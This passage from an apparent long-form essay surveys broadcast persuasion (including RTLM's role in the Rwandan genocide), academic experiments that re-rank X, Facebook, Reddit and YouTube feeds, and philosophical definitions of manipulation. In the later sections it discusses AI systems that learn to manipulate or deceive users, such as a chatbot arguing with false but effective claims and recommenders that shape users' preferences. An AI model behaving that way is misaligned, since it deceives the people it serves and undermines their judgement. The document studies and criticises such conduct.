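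The programmes had no political message, so ordinary propaganda can't explain this. The effect came from the heaviest viewers, who were the very young and the elderly. Durante and colleagues found that people who had watched the programmes as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, and they argue that this left them more open to populist rhetoric. Loyalty to a familiar network may also have contributed, especially among the elderly, whose schooling was long over. Whether a vote for Berlusconi counts as harm depends on one's politics, but weaker reasoning among people who watched as children is harder to defend.

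La Ferrara (2015), in *Mass Media and Social Change*, distinguishes the influence of information and role models from television's effect on how people spend their time. The effect on people's time can be harmful whatever the programme is about. IGC's *Fighting poverty with soap operas* describes research in which better reception led people to watch and listen more, join fewer social activities and report less trust in others. A benevolent system that filled people's evenings with excellent films about their neighbours could have the same drawback.

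The worst case is the Rwandan hate radio station RTLM, which began in 1993 as talk radio and gradually worked in jokes and commentary against the Tutsi. During the genocide, it broadcast calls for their extermination. Rwanda's hills block the signal in some villages but not in others nearby, and Yanagizawa-Drott used this difference in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) to estimate how much the station added to the killing. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the broadcasts, or roughly 10% of the overall violence. Violence also rose in neighbouring villages without reception, and for militia violence this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

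Critics have objected that people in villages with good reception did not necessarily listen to RTLM. Radios were scarce. Even a decade later, only 53% of Paluck's participants owned one, though many others listened with neighbours. If villagers with good reception rarely heard RTLM, something else about their villages may explain the violence. The political scientist Scott Straus has argued that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. As Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out, the estimate can't refute him. It compares villages in a country where war and organised killing were already under way, so it doesn't show what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime.

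The figure of 51,000 is therefore uncertain, but RTLM was the same kind of broadcasting as *New Dawn*. Both relied on a popular medium, familiar voices and an audience that listened together.

### Shared broadcasts and private feeds

The successful programmes had some advantages in common. They told good stories, many of them over months or years, and people talked about them. Viewers also had little else to choose from. For example, Globo had a near-monopoly on soap operas. A private feed has only some of these advantages.

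Feeds can easily reproduce long exposure, since people already open them every day. Long exposure may matter less than producers assume, given that *Shuga* worked in under three hours and the Egyptian film in half that. Holding attention is harder, because someone watching Shorts can leave after two seconds, whereas participants in the Nigerian and Egyptian trials had agreed to sit through the programme. A serial also depends on viewers seeing the same characters again, and a feed that picks each clip separately won't ensure this unless its operator designs it to.

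Viewers now have far more rival channels to choose from, but the operator of a feed is in a position closer to Globo's, because a passive viewer sees whatever the feed shows her until she switches to another app.

Educational programmes should still teach fairly well when viewers move to private feeds. A child can learn to count from *Sesame Street* without knowing whether the neighbours' children are watching, and facts about HIV testing are equally useful to someone alone with a phone. In The New Republic's *What media got wrong about our Sesame Street education study*, Kearney and Levine came close to proposing a benevolent default for small children. They noted that the average American preschooler watches four hours of television a day and suggested using that time to show children something beneficial, but they left the choice of programme to parents, preschools and daycare centres.

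Norms are the most doubtful case, because people can't see what is in their neighbours' feeds. View counts help only a little, because a Rwandan farmer who knows that two million strangers have watched a film about intermarriage still doesn't know what people in the next house think.

*Using Social Media to Change Gender Norms* (Donati, Orozco and Rao, 2022) reports a trial on Facebook Messenger in India that sent young adults less than 25 minutes of video about violence against women, as either a humorous fake reality show or a documentary series with explicit calls to action. All participants were also offered a profile picture frame reading "End Violence Against Women". According to the World Bank's *Combating regressive gender norms and violence against women through social media*, the documentary raised the share who added the frame by 7.5 percentage points, or 91%, which implies an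 increase from about 8% to 16%. A year and a half later, more than 34,000 people had used the frame.

Adding a frame takes little effort, and many of the 34,000 may have copied a friend without changing their minds. But copying is partly how a norm spreads, since each frame shows the user's friends where she stands. The study's participants were unusually willing. Orozco reports in *Evaluating the Power of Stories* that about 33,000 people clicked on the advertisement for the study, and only 16% of them completed the first survey. A recommender system wouldn't need anyone to click on an advertisement, so it would reach far more people, but they would be less interested.

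Other attempts to use private channels have been less encouraging. During the pandemic, Christia, Larreguy and Parker-Magyar tested material from an Egyptian women's organisation on WhatsApp, Facebook and television. Mousa and colleagues report that it produced little change in attitudes, perhaps because it had no dramatised characters. The *Berry Leaves* campaign reached nearly 30 million people on social media in 2023, but the trial used group screenings, so it can't show whether clips on a phone had any effect.

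Streaming hasn't ended shared viewing altogether. *Adolescence*, a Netflix series about a 13-year-old accused of murdering a girl, passed 120 million views in about a month, according to Think Global Health's *Netflix's Adolescence*, and parents and reviewers discussed it widely. An operator who wanted to shift a norm could show everyone the same drama in the same week and tell them that everyone had been shown it. The operator would have to give up personalisation for that slot but may lose little by doing so, since personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive.

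A shared broadcast also lets people object. When Egyptian television showed *Faten Amal Harby*, a drama about a divorced mother fighting for custody of her children, the religious authority Al-Azhar condemned it, citizens filed blasphemy complaints and supporters defended it in the press. Everyone was arguing about the same episodes. If a feed showed each household a different drama, critics would struggle to find out what there was to object to. The effects would also be harder to study. Much of the evidence on broadcasting comes from comparing places that received a signal with places that didn't because of hills, weak transmitters or slow expansion. A feed doesn't have these gaps in coverage, so researchers would have to rely on experiments instead.

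## Feeds re-ranked for the public good

Researchers who study broadcasting could find comparison groups in places where hills or weak transmitters limited reception. To learn what a better feed would do, researchers have to make one, and until recently only the companies could, because they control the ranking. The Facebook experiments of 2020 and the X experiment of 2023 compared feeds that the companies already offered or had agreed to try. Academics can now change people's feeds without the company's help.

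### Changing the order inside the browser

When a participant opens X, the researchers' browser extension (a small program added to a web browser) intercepts the posts X has sent before they appear on the screen. It sends the text to the researchers' server, where a classifier (software that labels or scores text) rates each post. The server returns a new order, sometimes with posts removed or added, and the browser displays the result. The researchers mostly rearrange posts that X has already selected.

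Sending posts through a server to be re-ranked takes time, which could distort the comparison, since people might use a re-ranked feed less because it was slow. So in the largest experiment, the control group's posts went through the same server and came back unchanged after the same half-second delay.

Extensions of this kind don't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. The classifiers mostly process text, and in the largest experiment, photos and videos without captions kept their original positions. The method is better suited to feeds of written posts than to video feeds.

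### More and less hostility on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used the method on X in July and August 2024, the summer Joe Biden left the presidential race and a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump. *Science* published the work in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

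A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship and biased treatment of disputed facts. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who completed a ten-day study. After three days with the normal feed, one group had hostile posts moved far down the feed, while another had extra hostile posts added that suited their own politics. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and answered short surveys that appeared among the posts.

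| Difference from the control group (points out of 100) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All of these differences are statistically significant but imprecise. The 2.1 in the first row could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody checked whether the change in warmth lasted more than a day after the study.

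The two treatments were very different in size. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The first treatment cut the number of hostile posts by 91%, or about 15 a day, and the second raised it by 23%, or about four. Adding four hostile posts apparently did as much harm as removing 15 did good. The margins of error are wide, so this could be chance, but if adding a hostile post does have a larger effect than removing one, that would be bad news for a system meant to benefit its users.

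Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. The cleaner feeds probably reduced use of X slightly. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports from the published version of the paper that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the 2024 version, they also liked fewer posts (4.2% instead of 5.0%), but the differences in time and likes were too small to distinguish from chance.

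### Ranking by what both sides value

A feed that pushes hostile posts down still needs a way to choose what replaces them. One option is bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts that people on opposing sides both find valuable. Suppose the average Republican would rate post A at 5 out of 5 and the average Democrat would rate it at 2, while both would rate post B at 3. Adding the ratings puts A first, by 7 to 6. Ranking by the lower of the two ratings puts B first, by 3 to 2, because a high rating from one side can't offset a low rating from the other.

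X uses a version of this idea in Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. Meta once used the idea as a signal for ranking comments, according to a leaked company document cited in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

Stray and colleagues ran the largest test so far of bridging and related ideas. They invited other researchers to submit rankings that might benefit society, and a panel of academics judged the entries. The experiment used three of these entries and two rankings that the organisers chose and Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded. From September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election, a browser extension applied one of the five rankings, or none, to each participant's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds.

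*Uprank Bridging* put posts and comments in order of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the same qualities but subtracted points for bad ones:

score = constructive qualities − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity.

Divisive rhetoric includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and toxicity includes insults and threats. A heartfelt but furious post might score 0.6 for constructive qualities, 0.5 for divisive rhetoric and 0.3 for toxicity. The first ranking puts it above a calm post that scores 0.3 for constructive qualities and 0 for the other two. The second ranking gives the furious post 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.2, which puts it below the calm post's 0.3.

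*Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defied expectations. The researchers' examples include a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans and the news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. *Add News* inserted articles from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, on subjects the person already read about. These articles made up as much as 15% of the feed.

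### What the five rankings changed

The main measure of affective polarization combined how much more warmly a person felt towards her own party than the other one with how much more comfortable she was having friends in her own party than in the other. Asterisks in the table mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Polarization (standard deviations) | Quality of experience (standard deviations) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
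|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

The gap in warmth narrowed by 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale, although that part of the measure is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that growth. It is also less than 4% of the average gap of about 40 degrees.

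About half of the improvement seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which narrows the gap but doesn't reconcile anyone with their opponents. Stray and colleagues compare the result with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but this comparison makes it look larger than it is. The 2.1 degrees were all extra warmth towards the other side, and the equivalent here would be roughly 0.7.

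People given the new rankings also trusted others slightly more. Their well-being, empathy for the other party and support for political violence didn't detectably change. Their knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even with *Add News*. Among participants who weren't Democrats, it fell by 0.15 standard deviations. That drop could be a fluke, since the researchers compared many subgroups and tested knowledge with only five headlines at a time, some of them altered to be false.

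People reported slightly worse experiences on average when researchers asked whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly or seen something they considered bad for the world. The decline came mainly from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, which both added posts from accounts people didn't follow. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Jonathan Stray suggests that more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", and admits that nobody tested the rankings on users beforehand.

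### Time spent

The announcement's title is only barely fair. Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. In the browsers the researchers could observe, participants averaged only about three minutes a day on X and five and a half on Facebook, so time changed by about a tenth on X and a fifteenth on Facebook. Across all three sites combined, people spent about 2% less time.

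The increase on X may also be less general than it appears. The simple average of the five separate effects on X is 0.13 minutes, less than half of the 0.32 reported for all five together. The 0.32 is almost identical to the combined figure for the two rankings that only reorder posts, and the figures for Facebook and Reddit show the same match. It is safer to conclude that those two rankings increased use of X than that benevolent ranking in general does. *Diverse Approval*, which follows the idea of bridging most literally, reduced use of X by half a minute.

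Stray and colleagues don't know why X differed from the other two sites. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, guesses that X had promoted infuriating posts so heavily that they no longer kept people engaged, and that participants found the new rankings a relief. If he is right, X could have gained users' time and goodwill by making its feed less hostile. Even if he is wrong, the experiment undermines the assumption that every platform has already found the ranking that holds people longest.

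### Who stayed in the experiment

Recruitment was a struggle. More than 250,000 people began the screening survey, at a total recruitment cost of over $400,000, and the researchers believe they briefly exhausted the American market-research industry. The numbers then fell at every stage:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Completed the first survey | 16,823 |
| Kept the extension for a week and entered the analysis | 9,386 |
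| Completed the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Completed the final survey in January | 3,739 |

People with re-ranked feeds were no more likely to drop out than the control group, so the dropouts probably didn't create a false effect. But those who remained were unusually patient, and far fewer answered the final survey than the roughly 12,000 the researchers had hoped for. The organisers blame some of the early dropouts on confusion about when participants would be paid.

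The sample also leaned left, with 62% identifying as Democrats or closer to the Democrats. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, which most people don't. Polarization fell by about the same amount among Democrats and everyone else, so the political imbalance matters less than it might. The reliance on desktops probably matters more, because participants could avoid the treatment by using their phones.

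The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance. If none had changed, and the ten were independent, the chance of at least one passing the 5% test by accident would be about 40%. The polarization result would therefore be weak evidence by itself, but it is more believable because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction and because reducing hostility had already worked on X. Among participants who hadn't used X before the experiment, however, the reduction was about half as large and not statistically significant. Perhaps re-ranking a feed reduces polarization more on X than on Facebook or Reddit.

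### Steering YouTube towards the news

The best evidence for video comes from *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024), which used a browser extension to change what YouTube recommended without rearranging anything on the page. The extension played news videos in a hidden tab every ten minutes. YouTube's software registered this as a sign that the viewer liked news and recommended more of it. The videos came from 39 reliable outlets, with a quarter leaning left, a quarter leaning right and the rest near the centre.

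YouGov recruited 2,142 Americans who regularly used YouTube, of whom 1,188 watched enough to enter the analysis. The hidden videos ran only in the second and third weeks of a four-week study. For the group that received them, the results were:

| News as a share of | Week 1 | Weeks 2 and 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos recommended | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

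In the control group, news stayed at around 4% of videos watched. A third group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section, but it had no measurable effect on how much news they watched. Changing which videos appeared in front of people quadrupled their news viewing. This shows how much a default can do, although the last column suggests that the effect weakened. In the fourth week, YouTube was still recommending plenty of news, yet people watched less than half as much of it as before. Viewers will follow changed recommendations for a while, but some of them go back to what they like.

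The nudged group didn't use YouTube less, and its recommendations became more politically mixed, especially for conservatives. Yu and colleagues found no effect on polarization, the accuracy of people's beliefs, political participation or support for democratic norms. But the experiment was too small to detect an effect as small as that of *Add News*. With 430 people in one group and 336 in the other, differences of 0.07 standard deviations are common by chance, and *Add News* reduced polarization by 0.044 over a much longer period.

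A simulation suggests that the position of news posts in a feed may matter more than their number. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, had language models play 13,835 users of X and react to feeds of 40 real posts. News received 1% of the simulated users' likes, comments and other actions in the ordinary feed, 8% when the researchers added two news posts at random places, and 12% when they added four. When they placed two news posts first and third, the share was 41%.

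Li and colleagues offer such simulations as an inexpensive way to choose what to test on people, and this one should be treated as no more than that. A language model takes in the whole feed at once and may give too much weight to the beginning. Still, people also pay more attention to the top of a feed, and when autoplay is on, the top suggestion plays automatically.

### What a whole platform might achieve

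Since 2019, YouTube has demoted borderline videos, which is something like applying a benevolent ranking to a whole platform. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues audited only the period after the demotions began, so they can't tell how much the demotions contributed to the moderating effect they found.

Stray and colleagues expect that a company that adopted their rankings would reduce polarization more than they did. It could change the feed on phones as well as desktops. Less polarized people would share fewer polarizing posts, and journalists and politicians would have a reason to write differently. The company could also leave the ranking on indefinitely. Conversations, quizzes and other brief attempts to reduce polarization shift the gap in warmth by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect usually fades.

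The point about phones is sound, but covering them too probably wouldn't multiply the effect by much. If half of a participant's use was on a desktop and the effect grew in proportion to exposure, covering her phone would raise the effect from 1.5 degrees to 3. Piccardi and colleagues, however, found an effect of 2.1 degrees when they told people to use X only in the browser and moved nearly all the hostile posts far down the feed. Their treatment lasted only a week, so a longer one might have had a larger effect.

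The argument about writers is the most important, but it is also the hardest to test because writers don't adapt to a feed that only a few thousand volunteers see. A politician whose insults stop reaching people might well become more civil. She might also learn to write insults that the classifier labels as compassion, or send her supporters to an app that still rewards open insults. X's users on any side could see bridging as a plot against them.

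Even a larger change might not matter. Six months of treatment did not change empathy or support for political violence, and scholars disagree about whether warmer feelings towards the other party protect democracy at all. In YouTube experiments by Liu and colleagues, slanted recommendations barely moved opinions, which is another reason not to expect too much from rearranging videos. My guess is that a platform-wide version would warm feelings by more than 1.5 degrees, but not by enough for people to notice in their daily lives.

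### Somebody has to define "prosocial"

Each of these rankings contains judgements that a reasonable person could reject. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* penalises moral outrage, which would have counted against many campaigners who turned out to be right. *Challenging Stereotypes* filtered out posts that its classifier labelled strongly partisan or too pessimistic, even though a gloomy forecast can be accurate. *Diverse Approval* used a language model to predict what Republicans and Democrats would think of posts, rather than asking them, and the team didn't systematically check the predictions.

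Researchers have handled this discomfort in various ways. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X experiment with Piccardi, told Northeastern University that her team moved hostile posts instead of removing them because of "censorship concerns". Users could still find the posts if they scrolled far enough, but most people don't, so the difference between moving and removing a post is smaller in practice than in principle.

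Yu and colleagues openly defend their judgement that citizens should watch verified news. They accept that critics may find this elitist, but argue that giving people only what they want is like serving ice cream for breakfast and cake for dinner. They also cite evidence that users say they want more factual content. The comparison assumes that news is good for people in the way that healthy food is, but their own experiment found no benefit to the people who watched more of it.

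Another approach lets each user define the good. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes feeds that weight posts by the values a person reports in a survey. In tests, participants saw such a feed beside the one that Twitter's engagement ranking would have produced from the same posts. Letting users choose the values avoids imposing one idea of the good on everyone, but it does not guarantee reconciliation, because somebody who values loyalty to her own side may see more posts that express it.

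Stanford University (2025) likewise presents the re-ranking tool as a possible way for users to control their own feeds. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let people on the social network Bluesky pick a prosocial feed or design one. People who pick the prosocial feed will have agreed to its definition of "prosocial" and will tend to be those who already wanted less hostility, while passive viewers will keep whatever feed the app opens with.

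## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Most participants in the experiment that moved hostile posts on X noticed no difference, although the change affected how warmly people felt towards the other party. They had agreed to take part in a study, but in 2012 Facebook's data scientists did something similar without asking users. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) recounts how they altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative posts themselves, and the same happened with positive ones. The experiment alarmed many people because a company that could do this could also make its users sadder, angrier or more forgiving.

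People who call an influence manipulation usually mean that it is wrong because of how it works on a person, not only because of its results. Rational persuasion offers reasons that the person can weigh, while coercion uses force or threats. Philosophers generally place manipulation between the two but disagree about what distinguishes it. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a man who wants to change a woman's plans. He could charm her, exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. These tactics all seem manipulative but have little else in common.

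### Four definitions

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It usually works by exploiting a weakness in how someone makes decisions. For example, software might infer from a girl's messages that she feels ugly this evening and show her an advertisement for a diet. She can't allow for an influence she doesn't know about, so someone else has partly made a decision that feels like her own.

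In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk answers with cases in which nothing is hidden. In one, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. In another, a moderate Republican knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to make her angry, and she gets angry anyway. Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman's flattery stops being manipulation whenever the buyer sees through it. Governments might then conclude that they should educate buyers and leave salesmen alone.

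Defenders of the definition can reply that someone who notices an influence and gives in to it has either accepted a bad reason or faced coercion. That reply seems strained in Janice's case, since she could still have gone to New York and her father made no threat.

On an older view, manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) called an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In his 2025 version, manipulation fails to respect that capacity. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked. Sunstein gave a milder example in *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (American Academy of Sciences and Letters, 2026). He told his interviewer that he had spent 15 years on his book, had two children and two dogs, and didn't know how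 he would cope if readers disliked it, then pointed out that he had just manipulated the audience.

However, much innocent influence has little to do with reflection. Frightening pictures of diseased lungs may tell smokers nothing new, but they aren't obviously manipulative, and neither is dressing well for a job interview. Sunstein can use the word "sufficiently" to exclude such cases, but only by also judging how much reflection a decision deserves, which may be very little when choosing a film.

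Noggle's own account concerns what the influence produces. It holds that, ideally, beliefs are true, attention goes to what matters and emotions fit the situation. In his 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such ideals, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. The account also covers manipulation that uses true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling her about real, recent crashes.

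Nagging is harder to explain this way, because a parent who gives in and buys a phone may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. Noggle's 2025 version therefore also counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake. Philosophers also disagree about whose standards count. Noggle's early account is "influencer-centered", a term from the title of Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024), so on that account a man who sincerely preaches nonsense manipulates nobody. Others prefer an objective standard, by which his sincerity makes no difference.

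Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it will reveal to that person any reasons they have for doing so. This definition fits recommender systems well. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* applies it to YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which may offer an extremist video because it will keep the viewer watching, whether or not it reveals to them any reason to watch.

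But the definition is very broad. It covers someone who tells a joke to cheer up a friend, because they don't care whether the joke reveals a reason to be cheerful. It also covers a salesman who uses sound arguments only because they sell best, even though his customers hear only good reasons. Klenk accepts much of this breadth. He counts many parents and well-meaning designers of choices as manipulators, and suspects that manipulating young children is often permissible. Calling something manipulative in his sense therefore doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

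Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure short of coercion, or say that it can be either trickery or pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition can work, because cases only resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to ask which feature of an influence bothers us and whether it should.

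### Five cases

The table applies each definition to the same five cases. Viewers of the calmer feed don't know about the change, but the chatbot announces that it is trying to persuade. The philosophers have not judged most of these cases themselves, so the verdicts are inferences from their definitions.

| | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Failure to respect reflection (Sunstein) | Faulty attitudes or choices (Noggle) | Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) |
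|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay left on by default | No | Slightly | Only if viewers act against their better judgement | Yes |
| Feed tuned for watch time | Probably | Yes, where it works through impulse | Sometimes | Yes |
| Soap opera written to change family norms | Only if the makers hide their aim | Slightly | No, if its lessons are sound | Depends on why the makers chose drama |
| Feed that quietly shows fewer hostile posts | Yes, though it exploits no obvious weakness | Somewhat | No, unless it gives a false picture | Yes |
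| Chatbot that openly argues with false but effective claims | Yes, because the falsehood is hidden | Deception, and perhaps manipulation too | Yes, if the operator knows the claims are false | Yes, if it is built only to persuade |

Autoplay is the most visible of the five, since a countdown shows what is about to happen. Defenders of the hidden-influence view have considered a similar practice, in which Uber queues a driver's next ride before the current one ends. They judged it not obviously manipulative, because drivers may feel pressure but can see what is going on. On Noggle's later account, a viewer who resolves to watch one episode but watches three out of weakness of will has made the relevant kind of mistake, while one who has fallen asleep has not. Klenk's definition is harsher because the next episode starts whether or not that reveals a reason to watch it. Netflix couldn't change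 this verdict by showing that viewers find autoplay convenient, since Klenk's test is whether the method reveals reasons, not whether they exist.

The feed tuned for watch time comes closest to counting as manipulation under all four definitions. Most users know that software picks the videos, but they can't easily find out which of their habits it exploits. Sunstein puts such a feed first in his list of test cases. Under Noggle's account, the case against the feed is weaker if it has simply found videos that deserve the viewer's attention. His account is also hard to apply to a system that doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

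Whether a soap opera manipulates its viewers depends largely on its honesty. Viewers in Rwanda or Egypt could probably tell that a drama had a message, but someone who mistakes a campaign for pure entertainment has less chance to question its message. On Noggle's account, the script also matters, because it may reward good behaviour more reliably than life does. A drama in which every girl who stays at school becomes rich would give viewers false hopes, even if staying at school is good advice.

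The definitions disagree most about the calmer feed, which is also the closest of the five to a benevolent system. Its operator influences people's feelings without telling them, which is enough to count as manipulation for Susser and colleagues. By Noggle's standard, the answer depends on how hostile people really are. The calmer feed might correct a false impression if the ordinary feed exaggerated the hostility, but if the ordinary feed was accurate, hiding 91% of the hostile posts could make opponents seem friendlier than they are.

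Unavoidable influence doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it, so an operator can't rebut the charge of manipulation just by pointing out that every feed, including a calmer and kinder one, has some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded underground train. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones meant to harm his rival, though, so the case doesn't show that the calmer feed is wrong.

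Disclosing the chatbot's aim doesn't make its claims true. Someone who knows it is meant to change her mind can be on her guard, but she can't check twenty claims in nine minutes. Sunstein discusses lying and deception separately from manipulation, so he could condemn the chatbot without calling it manipulative. Most surprisingly, under Klenk's definition a chatbot trained only to maximise changes of opinion would be manipulative even if all its claims were accurate, provided it used them because they worked.

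### Manipulation without intentions

Software can learn manipulative methods that nobody chose, as the chatbot trained on simulated users' ratings did. Some philosophers would say that manipulation requires intentions, so such software only does something similar. Others weaken or drop that requirement. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even human manipulators need only aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* replaces intention with a requirement that the influence not be accidental, which recommender systems meet. One could also blame the designers if they failed to take enough care.

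Carroll and colleagues separate four questions that the word "manipulation" tends to combine: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether the influence does harm.

A system has an incentive to change a person when doing so would increase its reward, as with items A and B. It may not act on that incentive, for instance because it had too little data to discover the opportunity. A language model can also manipulate people without being rewarded for it, by imitating manipulative conversations in its training text.

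This definition of intent doesn't imply consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. The definition separates systematic patterns from accidents, such as a harmful recommendation made at random to gather data.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering could help detect intent in this sense, since it checks whether a system would recommend something else if it couldn't affect users' later preferences. But running the test requires access to the system's training, and the result wouldn't settle whether responding to incentives in this way counts as planning.

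Covertness is easier to recognise in principle, but it has degrees. A viewer may not know that a system is operating, or she may know that it is but not how it was trained. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness, but they don't settle which kind of ignorance matters. Harm is even harder to recognise, because people disagree about which changes in belief or taste are bad.

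Carroll and colleagues point out that manipulating a financial market is an offence in the United States only if it is intentional, whereas the United Kingdom has no such requirement. The British approach seems better suited to feeds, because a viewer who loses her evenings is just as badly off if the manipulation was unintended. A company that rewards watch time for years without checking how the system obtains it can't reasonably claim to be surprised by the result. Whether the company deserves punishment is a separate question, and the answer should depend partly on what it knew and what precautions it took.

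Cardiff University's *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* warns that people with good intentions may start manipulating others unwittingly once AI chooses or generates their messages. A charity that rewarded a system for every viewer who became less hostile might unintentionally train it to flatter, frighten or mislead viewers.

### When manipulation helps its target

Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because it harms people, since that would mean helpful manipulation is not wrong at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Most of us would forgive him, but it would still have been better if he had found an honest way to help. That suggests the manipulation counted against what he did, even though the benefit outweighed it.

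One explanation is that manipulation interferes with autonomy, the capacity to run one's own life. Irving interfered with Tonya's choice that evening, although he probably increased her autonomy over the following years. Massimo Renzo argues instead that even a manipulator who serves someone's own goals imposes on her the end of achieving them, and doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue them.

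Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much of what is wrong with manipulation. She thinks that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject every manipulative influence, since romance would hardly survive without some. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because people constantly use small manipulations to put others at ease. That argument is convincing for a host who calms a nervous guest, but less so for a company that adjusts the mood of 100 million people who can't respond in kind.

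Sunstein presents the disagreement as one between respect and welfare. If respect is what matters, a manipulator wrongs people by not letting them judge for themselves. If only welfare matters, the main objection is that people usually know their own interests better than outsiders do. The rule against manipulation is then a good rule of thumb, but it can fail when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the person, for example when the person is a smoker who desperately wants to quit. Sunstein's family faced a similar choice about lying. His mother told his father that the doctors had found nothing serious, although he had a brain tumour and about a year to live. In his 2025 chapter, Sunstein writes that he doesn't know whether she was wrong.

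Even on the welfare view, the exception would be hard to justify for a recommender system. His mother knew her husband, but a feed is based mainly on what people have watched, which is poor evidence of what is good for them. And if helpful manipulation is a wrong that benefits can outweigh, an operator should use it only when nothing more honest would work. The chatbot that argued people out of conspiracy theories succeeded even when they knew it was trying to persuade them. In a case like that, the operator would gain little by hiding the purpose and could not justify doing so.

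### The European Union's prohibition

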